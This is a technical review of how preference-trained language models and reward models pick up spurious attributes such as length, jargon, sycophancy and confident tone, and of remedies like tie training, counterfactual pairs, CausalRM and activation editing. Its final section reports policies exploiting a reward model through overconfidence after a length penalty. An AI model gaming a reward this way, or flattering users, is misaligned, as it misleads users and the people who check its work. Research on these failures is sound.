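A spurious attribute can therefore gain weight in two ways. It can differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, which is enough even if its correlation r with the causal attribute is zero. It can also be correlated with the causal attribute, which matters even if the average difference is zero. In that case, a positive r makes the spurious weight negative. For example, if better answers tend to be longer but chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average, the labels imply a preference for the shorter of two equally good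 answers, so the model learns to penalize length.

Suppose the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs differ by one unit in each attribute. The chosen answer has more of the causal attribute in 900 pairs and more of the spurious attribute in 850, and one answer has more of both attributes in 800. The average of x is then 0.8, the average of z is 0.7 and r is 0.6. In units of 2/β, the causal weight is 0.59 and the spurious weight is 0.34.

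The straight-line approximation is inaccurate for score differences this large. An exact logistic fit gives weights of 0.99 and 0.73, so the approximation understates the problem here.

### Why more of the same data does not help

The weights depend only on averages over the data source. More pairs from the same source make the estimates of those averages more precise, so the weights settle closer to 0.59 and 0.34, and the spurious weight does not shrink toward zero.

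Moya and colleagues split a policy's shortfall after deployment into a part from estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part from distribution shift, which remains however much data is collected. The spurious weight does no harm while the attribute keeps its old relationship with quality. But if the average of z changes from 0.7 to −0.7 in the example, the better answer's average score advantage falls from 1.43 to 0.47.

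The researchers also tested this on small neural networks, which did not receive the causal and spurious attributes separately. They trained the networks on 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, then tested them on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25% at every training size, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The exception for Bradley-Terry labels

The theorem seems to contradict a standard result in statistics. If labels follow a Bradley-Terry model, and the trained model can use every attribute in it, maximum likelihood recovers the true weights as the data grow. DPO's loss is a maximum-likelihood loss, and the true weight of a spurious attribute is zero. With enough data, training should therefore give that attribute a weight of zero, however strongly it correlates with the causal one, as long as the correlation isn't perfect.

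The two results are compatible. Suppose the annotators in the example respond only to the causal attribute and choose the answer with more of it 90% of the time. The table compares the 1,000 pairs they would produce with the original ones.

| The chosen answer has more of | Original example | Labels depend only on the causal attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | 775 | 720 |
| The causal attribute only | 125 | 180 |
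| The spurious attribute only | 75 | 20 |
| Neither | 25 | 80 |

In the last column, the average of z is 0.48, which equals r times the average of x. The two terms cancel, and the spurious weight is exactly zero in both the approximation and the exact logistic fit.

In the original example, the answer with more of the causal attribute wins 97% of the pairs where the attributes agree but only 62.5% where they disagree. The labels therefore depend on the causal attribute and also on either the spurious attribute or something that accompanies it.

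The theorem allows for this exception. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, and they explain in an appendix that this excludes cases of exact cancellation. Labels that depend only on causal attributes, in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, always produce this cancellation. It looks like an unlikely coincidence in the proof because the averages there can take any values.

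The researchers are right that their theorem does not require annotators to follow a Bradley-Terry model. But the spurious weight survives only if the labels depart from a Bradley-Terry model based solely on causal attributes that the policy can use. The appendices include several such departures. In some simulations, annotators respond directly to the spurious attributes, so the labels do not reflect quality alone. In another, a spurious attribute changes only when one particular causal attribute does, so no number of pairs could separate the two.

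### When every label is correct

The neural-network experiment shows how correct labels can teach a network to rely on the wrong attribute. The labels depended on a hidden measure of quality, which the networks could infer only from other attributes. The causal attributes reflected quality with a noise level of 1.0, while one spurious attribute had a noise level of 0.15. The spurious attribute was therefore good evidence of quality during training, and a network that ignored it would have predicted the labels less accurately.

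Language models may often be in this position, because correctness is much harder to detect than style. Suppose every label is right, but the model can identify the correct answer in only 80% of pairs. The correct answer is also the more confident one in 80% of pairs, and the two signals fail independently. The signals are then equally good evidence, and the formula above gives each a weight of 0.44. Training on more pairs would not change these weights, but improving the model's ability to detect correctness would.

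Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conclusion that unlimited data would separate correlated attributes therefore holds only if the model can detect every attribute that affects the preference. Otherwise, a spurious attribute may carry information that the model cannot get elsewhere.

A model can also pick up a temporary spurious weight during training. Training first moves each weight in proportion to the mean difference in its attribute, and only later accounts for the overlap between attributes. In the example where the final spurious weight is zero, small training steps first raise it to about 0.19. Developers who stop training early would keep some of that weight.

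One of the simulations shows a similar pattern. Moya and colleagues generated labels from the causal attributes alone. The spurious weight rose and then drifted down, but ended above the predicted value. They attribute the difference to scores outside the range where the straight-line approximation works, though unfinished training could also explain it.

Another simulation is harder to reconcile with the standard result. According to its listed settings, the labels again depended only on causal attributes. Yet when the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy stayed just below chance even with 50,000 training pairs. A model with nearly correct weights would not fail this way, and the settings do not explain the failure.

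### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers to the ordinary preference data. The method randomly labels one answer in each pair as chosen and leaves the loss unchanged.

Randomly labeling pairs of equally good answers reduces a model's bias toward longer answers. Suppose the model scores the longer answer in a pair 2 points higher. If the random label favors the longer answer, training pushes the gap up with a strength of only 0.12, because the model already gave that label a probability of 0.88. If the label favors the shorter answer, training pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.88. The gap therefore shrinks on average until it reaches zero, where the two pushes balance. A penalty on length has no such stopping point and can leave the model biased toward short answers.

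In the original example, let the added ties differ by one unit in the spurious attribute and not at all in the causal one. The spurious weight becomes

w = (2/β) × 0.22 ÷ (0.64 + number of ties per ordinary pair).

The table gives the weights in units of 2/β.

| Ties as a share of all pairs | Causal weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.13 |
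| 75% | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The causal weight rises toward 0.8, the value it would have if the model could not use the spurious attribute. In the exact logistic fit, when ties make up 25% of the data, the spurious weight halves from 0.73 to 0.36 and the causal weight barely changes. The researchers' proof for the general case needs an extra condition, which excludes sets of ties that would push the model further toward spurious attributes.

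Ties can work against spurious attributes that no one has identified, as long as the tied answers differ in them. They also suit partly informative attributes, such as length. If extra detail makes a long answer better than a short one, the two are not tied, so ties discourage length only where it doesn't affect quality.

When the neural networks had a large training set, making 25% of the pairs ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs from about 25% to about 70%. With small training sets, estimation error dominated and ties made little difference.

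### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues then tested tie training on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. The correct choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also included seven irrelevant details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees. In the training data, better hotels almost always had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff.

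The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 correctly labeled pairs. They tested it on new pairs that kept, removed or reversed this correlation. For the tie-trained versions, they added pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality until these made up 30% of the data. In the informative ties, one hotel had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least. In the uninformative ties, the irrelevant details followed the small remaining difference in quality.

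| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A model trained without ties lost 28 points of accuracy when the correlation reversed, even though every training label was correct. Adding informative ties recovered most of this loss without reducing accuracy on familiar pairs. The model still relied somewhat on irrelevant details. If it had ignored them, it would have done equally well on all three tests.

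The tie-trained models also saw more pairs, which could have helped. The uninformative ties partly control for this, because they added the same amount of data but produced a smaller gain on the reversed pairs, 13 points instead of 23. Uninformative ties still have random labels, so some of that 13-point gain may come from the mechanism described above. A comparison with the same number of extra ordinary pairs would have separated the two effects.

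Making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 11 points, half the 22-point gain when ties made up 50%.

The researchers demonstrated this under favorable conditions. They knew the true quality of every hotel, and the correlation in training was much stronger than most in real preference data. They did not test whether more ordinary pairs would have helped the language model, so the evidence on that point comes from the theory and the smaller networks.

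### Finding true ties with a fallible judge

In real data, someone has to decide which answers are equally good, and one reader in an online discussion of the research doubted that a fallible judge could do this. Suppose the training labels reflect a quick impression of quality. A more careful judgment would be closer to the truth but would probably share many of the same errors. Answers rated equal on careful judgment would then be only roughly equal in quality, and the remaining differences would not be random.

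The researchers agreed that tie training cannot improve a model beyond the best judgment available, but it can reduce the weight the model gives to features that make an answer look good at a glance. They think it can help when a model learns the wrong attribute from correct labels, but do not expect it to fix incorrect labels.

Suppose the judge in the worked example is biased and unknowingly treats one unit of the spurious attribute as worth 0.3 units of the causal one. In each pair the judge considers tied, the answer with more of the spurious attribute is then slightly worse. If such pairs make up 25% of the data, the spurious weight falls from 0.34 to 0.29, whereas true ties would lower it to 0.23.

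The two weights the model learned without ties have a ratio of 0.58. If the judge's exchange rate is also 0.58, the model already scores the tied answers equally, so the ties have no effect. If the judge's rate is higher, the ties make the model rely more on the spurious attribute. Tie training therefore helps only if the judge who selects the ties is less biased than the model trained without them.

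Asking the same judge to pick a winner from each nearly equal pair would probably be riskier than labeling those pairs at random, because style most easily sways close decisions. A judge who favors length would label many of the longer answers as chosen. Random labels do not add that bias, even when the answers are not exactly equal.

The researchers suggest two practical ways to get ties. Annotators could mark answers as equally good, and developers could keep those pairs for training instead of discarding them. Or a language model could rewrite an answer in many ways while trying to preserve its quality, and annotators could check the results.

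### Selecting the most useful ties

A tie has little effect if the model already gives both answers similar scores. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses this to get more from a limited number of ties.

The method first trains a model without ties and uses it to score candidate ties. The simpler selection rule keeps the ties whose answers differ most in score. The other estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious attributes, which requires more computation. In a linear simulation the two rules performed about equally well, and 100 ties with large score gaps were as useful as about 300 random ones.

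The researchers tested the rules on a new version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. For the emoji task, they inserted blue diamonds into pairs of safe and unsafe answers, usually putting more in the safe answer. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy without diamonds. The table shows results for the same Llama model with 500 ties, chosen either at random or by the simpler rule.

| Task and test | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
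|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% |

A model could do well on reversed pairs by learning the opposite shortcut, such as preferring fewer diamonds. That shortcut would not help on the tests with the correlation removed, where the number of diamonds carries no information. Selection improved accuracy on both kinds of test, so it seems to have reduced reliance on the spurious attribute.

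A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave similar results. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, selecting the largest gaps raised accuracy from 27% to 63% on hotels and from 63% to 71% on emojis.

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy where the shortcut works. On the emoji task, training with all 2,000 available ties reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% when the original correlation still held. There was no such loss on the hotel task.

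The timing of the ties also mattered. The models above were trained on ordinary pairs and ties together from the start. When the researchers instead continued training a finished hotel model with all the ties, its accuracy improved, but the average squared gap between tied answers rose from 27 to 33. Training with ties from the start reduced it to 0.5. Someone who checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the finished model had become less sensitive to irrelevant details.

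Selecting ties by their score gaps works only if the ties are real. They were real in these experiments because the researchers created each one by editing an attribute they knew to be irrelevant. If a fallible judge supplied the ties, a large gap could also reflect a real difference in quality that the judge missed. The rule would tend to select these mistaken ties, and training on them with random labels would teach the model to ignore the difference.

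## Methods that separate attributes in data and in reward models

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers to the preference data. Developers can also add pairs in which they have changed one attribute, limit the information a reward model can use, or edit the internal activations of a finished model. The choice depends largely on what they know in advance. Some methods require them to know which attribute is spurious or to have a reliable way to rewrite answers, while others rely on assumptions about the data instead.

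### Rewriting each answer twice

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used counterfactual pairs to measure how reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote each answer to have more of that attribute.

GPT-4o rewrote the original answer to add an attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. For jargon, it added specialist terms and then replaced them with everyday words. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting was present in both. Comparing a rewrite with the original would be misleading, because rewriting can also change the tone or fix small mistakes.

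Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers then calculated two measures for each reward model. Skew is how often the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them often. For example, if both choose the more flattering answer in half the pairs, they could make opposite choices in every pair.

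These measures suit partly informative attributes because they compare reward models with people's preferences rather than assuming the attribute should never matter. People chose the longer version in 34% of pairs, while four reward models chose it in 60% on average. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. Both people and the models chose lists about 90% of the time. Across all five attributes, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs.

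On average, the attributes had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a clear positive correlation with the reward model's (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in Skywork, the preference data behind all four models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Those imbalances could have taught the models to favor lists and jargon. But for length and vagueness, the training labels correlated with the attribute about as much as people's choices did in the experiment, so a simple imbalance in the labels doesn't seem to explain why the models favored long and vague answers more than people did.

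### Training on the rewritten answers

To correct the reward models, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each attribute, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed almost the same. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

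| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance variation. The slight increases for lists and sycophancy could be noise, but the method gives a reason to expect them. The answer with the added attribute always loses, so the model learns to penalize the attribute instead of ignoring it, as it would if the pairs were labeled as ties. The original models already chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so a penalty moved them further from people's preferences.

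Even for jargon, the models learned how often people prefer it, but apparently not in which pairs. After training, they chose the version with more jargon in about 22% of pairs, almost the same rate as people. But they still disagreed with people on at least 33% of pairs, close to the 34% expected if models and people had chosen independently at those rates.

One round of training can cover several attributes. Training with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced disagreement by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. But developers still have to name each attribute, rewrite answers to change that attribute and little else, and collect human judgments to find out whether the model overvalues it.

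### Starting from the attributes that matter

A developer who doesn't know which spurious attributes a model has learned can start from the causal ones. Crome, the method that Srivastava and colleagues built on their causal model, uses a language model to list the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of these attributes, and the better version becomes the chosen answer.

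These pairs could teach a new shortcut, because a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers and attaches each pair to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the method treats them as tied. If their scores differ by d, the loss is

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d),

which is lowest when d is 0. This is the average loss that tie training's random labels would produce.

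An earlier method called RRM also uses answers to other questions but doesn't rewrite them, so it needs neither a list of attributes nor a rewriting model. However, its extra comparisons don't isolate accuracy or any other single attribute, so they mostly teach the model to recognize whether an answer fits the question.

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry models built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

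| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome outscores RRM mainly on safety and does worse on difficult chat. Some of the gain may also come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the new answers and may have transferred information about what makes an answer safe. Crome still beat RRM, 85.2% to 82.5%, when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, rewrote the answers and the reward model compared two answers directly. But Gemma 3 27B was also much larger than the reward model, so it could have had the same effect.

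reWordBench tests robustness more directly by changing answers in ways that should not affect their ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. However, its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Its lead therefore comes more from higher accuracy on RewardBench than from greater resistance to the changes.

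The ties seem to help, since every version of Crome that included them was more robust than a version with only the rewritten pairs. But even with ties, a reward model could learn to give equal scores to two irrelevant answers and still favor the longer of two relevant ones. Crome also depends on the language model's list of causal attributes. If the list leaves out tact, for example, no rewritten pair will teach the reward model to value it.

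### Limiting what the reward can use

A reward model normally computes its score from a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. CausalRM, the reward model introduced in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, converts this list into two shorter ones. The reward can use the 128 numbers in the causal part but not the 512 in the non-causal part. Four training goals determine what goes where:

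- The causal part should predict the preference labels while carrying as little other information as possible.
- The non-causal part should not predict the labels. A second output layer tries to predict them from it, and training adjusts the rest of the model to make those predictions worse.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so that the model doesn't simply discard information.
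- A separate penalty keeps the non-causal part from growing without limit.

With CausalRM, developers don't have to name any spurious attribute or rewrite any answers. To test the method, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the HH training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training with the added phrase reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points, from 70.6% to 59.2%, but reduced CausalRM's by only 1.7 points, from 72.3% to 70.6%.

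The paper describes this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with any of the user's beliefs. The result shows resistance to a fixed opening phrase, which is much easier to recognize than agreement with a false claim.

A second experiment used counterfactual pairs, made by changing only the final answer of a mathematical solution from correct to wrong or the reverse. CausalRM's score moved in the right direction about 86% of the time, compared with about 64% for an ordinary reward model. Its scores also varied less with the length of a solution than those of a two-head model designed to remove length bias.

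PPO training with CausalRM also raised the average share of problems a policy solved on two mathematics tests from 66.9% to 74.0%. Training with an ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8%.

### Why the split might work

The training goals don't obviously explain these results. They separate information that predicts the labels from information that doesn't, but a spurious attribute is a problem because it does predict the labels. The planted phrase predicted them very well. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, the answer with the phrase was the chosen one in 94% of pairs where only one answer had it. Training should therefore have moved the phrase out of the non-causal part and into the causal part, where it could affect the reward.

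Removing the limit on information in the causal part reduced accuracy on the HH test by only 0.5 points, while removing the second output layer reduced it by 3.3. This suggests that the limit did little to keep the phrase out of the causal part. The second output layer may matter more because both parts come from the same underlying language model. When training makes the labels harder to predict from the non-causal part, it may weaken the most easily detected signals throughout the language model, including the phrase. If so, the method should work best when the spurious attribute is easier to detect than quality. It might also weaken a causal attribute that is easy to detect, such as whether an answer is in the right language.

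The paper proves that the causal part can be recovered, up to a reversible change in how the model represents it. The proof requires data from several environments, such as different groups of annotators or different models that write the answers. The spurious attributes must vary between environments while the effect of the causal attributes on the reward stays the same. The learned causal part must also look the same in every environment. CausalRM's training doesn't use separate environments or check this condition, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained model has found the right split.

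Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a similar split can be recovered under two other sets of conditions.

In one case, developers can measure the spurious attribute or a substitute for it, such as word count. If everything in the text related to that measurement varies enough as the measurement changes, the method can recover all the information that is statistically independent of the measurement. Independence is a demanding condition for preference data. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness is not independent of length, so the method discards it along with the padding.

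Developers who can't measure the spurious attribute can instead use labels from several annotators. If each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some underlying attributes, and the annotators differ enough, this method can recover the attributes they all use. These are the causal ones only if every annotator responds to every causal attribute and no spurious attribute influences them all. For example, if every annotator is slightly impressed by a confident tone, confidence will look like a causal attribute.

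Ng and colleagues tested the case with a measured attribute, using small language models. They added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then varied how often it accompanied correct answers in the test data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, while that of the model trained with their method never fell below 63%. In another test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The lowest accuracy was 31% for the ordinary model and 60% for theirs. Their method prevented the worst failures, but 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

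### Penalizing several attributes at once

Developers who can measure the spurious attributes can also penalize them directly, without splitting the representation. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several attributes together. Their method, PRISM, measures length and variety of vocabulary by formula and uses GPT-4o to rate attributes such as sycophancy. The loss for each pair is

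−ln σ(d − λ₁K),

where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar measurements and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting K means that the model needs a larger score difference to achieve the same loss on pairs with similar measurements. The method therefore learns more from pairs in which the listed attributes can't explain the label. A second term adds λ₂ times the squared correlation between the reward and each attribute.

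On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But its accuracy was 90.6% on the easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and only 46.9% on the hard pairs, where the incorrect answer does. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on both. As with the length corrections, there was a strong preference within pairs, in this case for elaborate style, despite near-zero correlations across the dataset.

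Researchers who name the attributes can also name the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues collect ratings from GPT-4o for attributes that include creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty applies to these as it does to sycophancy, it discourages the model from rewarding helpfulness. The penalty weights were small, at most 0.1, which may have limited any damage.

### Removing a direction from a finished model

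The methods above require developers to train or fine-tune a reward model. Fein and colleagues instead edit the activations of an already trained reward model each time it scores an answer. The edit relies on the assumption that answers with more of an attribute lie further along the direction that represents it in the activations.

To find the direction for hedging, they give the reward model pairs of answers that are identical except for the hedge. They record the activations h in the last layer for each answer, average them separately for the hedged and direct versions, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction p. To remove it, they replace the activations with

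h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 1, nothing remains along that direction. The reward model then calculates its score from the edited activations as usual.

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations h with weights w, the edit subtracts α(w·p)(p·h) from it. Here p·h is the model's internal measure of the attribute, and w·p is the weight the score gives that measure. Because this weight can be positive or negative, the same procedure can remove either a preference for the attribute or a penalty against it. This is useful for length, since reward models can be biased toward longer or shorter responses.

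Removing a direction reduced the penalties for padding and hedging described earlier. Fein and colleagues also tested whether an answer's position in a list of options affects its score. All five reward models had some position bias, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. DeBERTa strongly favored the last option. The correction clearly reduced the bias in three of the five models.

These attributes suit the method because a developer can easily change them without changing the answer. If the developer moves the correct option from A to D or adds a fixed hedge, the average difference contains little besides the attribute. The corrections also had little effect on general accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, was 70.1% both before any correction and after the hedging correction, and 69.3% after the length and position corrections, whether applied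 separately or all together.

### Choosing the pairs and the strength

The direction depends on the pairs used to find it. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems to find the length direction, then removed it when testing the models on RewardBench 2. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B had penalized padded mathematical solutions but tended to score longer answers higher on the broader test, so removing the penalty strengthened that tendency. The researchers consider this the expected result, but a developer trying to reduce length bias in ordinary conversation might not expect it.

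On AlpacaEval prompts, removing a new direction found using other prompts from the benchmark reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The earlier adjustment based on answers of similar length had slightly raised this correlation. When the reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, removing the direction slightly raised accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

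The strength of the correction also matters. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence lowered the correlation between the AllenAI model's preferred confidence level and its correctness from 0.27 to 0.10, while a partial correction (α = 0.5) raised it to 0.33. The partial correction evidently removed some of the bias while preserving more of the useful information.

### Agreement and model-specific style

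The method failed for sycophancy because agreement with the user overlaps with signals the reward model needs. Suppose, as a simplification, that correctness has its own direction in the activations and that the score depends only on how far an answer lies along it. If the cosine between this direction and the one for agreement is k, removing the agreement direction leaves 1 − k² of the reward for correctness. A cosine of 0.3 leaves 91% of that reward, 0.6 leaves 64%, and 0.9 leaves 19%.

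Better preference pairs might reduce the overlap between agreement and correctness if it comes from the preference data, for instance because answers that agreed with the user were more often correct. They won't help if the reward model represents agreement and correctness in similar ways. In that case, the model needs further training, perhaps on equal numbers of true and false user claims.

Fein and colleagues label sycophancy a "high-complexity" bias and length a "low-complexity" one, mainly according to whether removing a direction works. The labels therefore describe that result more than they explain it.

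They also found that reward models respond to the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, they calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen, for example, probably resembles Qwen's own writing. The average absolute correlation between this measure and the reward was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4.

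This could be a problem when developers use a reward model to train a policy whose style it favors. The policy would receive higher scores for familiar phrasing, whatever the quality of its answers. However, part of the correlation may be legitimate, because some language models write better answers than others and the experiment doesn't hold quality fixed.

Fein and colleagues expect that removing a single direction would not work for style, because a model's style is mixed with the content of its answers and varies between prompts. Finding the direction would require pairs of answers with the same content in two models' styles. A developer could ask one model to rewrite the other's answers, but the rewriting might also correct errors or add explanations, so the direction would include some of the quality the reward model is supposed to measure.

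## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Developers usually check that a corrected reward model no longer favors the target attribute and still ranks a fixed set of answers well. Neither check covers the policy they later train on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this policy may exploit a different attribute, a failure they call bias substitution. Their main example is a length penalty that shortened a model's answers but made the model less accurate and slightly more confident.

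### The penalty experiment

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. This reinforcement-learning algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalize hedging. The policy's reward was

score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100),

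with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, every 100 tokens cost the policy 8 points. The researchers did four training runs at each setting, with different random seeds.

The researchers then gave each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which a model answers in its own words, and asked it for the probability that each answer was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. In the sycophancy test, a user challenged the model's answers, and the researchers counted how many correct answers the model changed to wrong ones.

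| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| Separation of correct from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

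Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the later changes. At λ = 8, the changes in length, trivia accuracy, confidence, calibration and separation were all statistically significant. At λ = 4, only the change in length was clearly significant. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the four runs at λ = 8 give a 95% interval of 29% to 52%.

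Lamparth and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to the length penalty on hedging. Models tend to write more when they are unsure, and a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds about nine tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.7 points at λ = 8. The reward model already gave such phrases lower scores. However, the test measured confidence as a number, and "90%" is no shorter than "60%". If the explanation is right, the policy must have learned to hedge less in its wording and generalized this to its numerical estimates.

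### Could shorter answers explain the lost accuracy?

Average confidence exceeded trivia accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The model became more overconfident mainly because it got more questions wrong without becoming less confident. A shift toward confident wording doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

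Brevity is an obvious alternative explanation. The MMLU result doesn't rule it out, because the model answers those questions with a single letter and has nothing to shorten. The stable score suggests only that the model kept its general knowledge. The trivia test asks for just a guess and a probability, so the penalty probably didn't remove a long explanation the model needed. But the paper doesn't report how long the trivia answers were, and a model that had learned to stop early might have given incomplete ones. The researchers also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy, though they think an increase is unlikely.

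Two useful controls would be to tell the unpenalized policy to answer as briefly as the penalized one, and to train another policy on the length penalty without the reward model's score. If that second policy lost as much accuracy and gained as much confidence, the reward model's higher scores for confident answers would explain little of the result.

The penalty also seems to have done more than cancel a length bias. Unpenalized training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training. At λ = 4, answers were already slightly shorter than before training, and the other changes were small. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the unclear results at λ = 4 to having only four runs. That is plausible, since trivia accuracy and confidence moved in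 the same directions as at λ = 8. Still, the experiment is better evidence against penalizing length heavily than against removing a length bias.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious attribute changed.

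| True quality | No other spurious attribute changed | Another spurious attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with side effects |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the informative part of length.

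Some of these labels are odd. A correction that halved the length of answers without affecting their quality would count as having no effect, although many users would welcome it. A change in another attribute counts in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery could count as substitution. The experiment's classification also depends on treating confidence as spurious. Without the penalty, a correct trivia answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 72% of the time, so confidence was partly informative. Someone who didn't consider confidence spurious would call the same result overcorrection, though the policy got worse under either label.

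### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

The same correction can affect different starting models differently, and a fixed set of answers may not resemble what any of those models writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example that uses only three attributes, adapted slightly here.

Suppose length, confidence and correctness are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and true quality is correctness alone. The reward model's score is

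length + confidence + correctness,

and the correction subtracts length. In this setting, training raises the average of an attribute by its covariance with the score, divided by β. This is a special case of Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem. With β = 1, removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model. The same rule applies to correctness.

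| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
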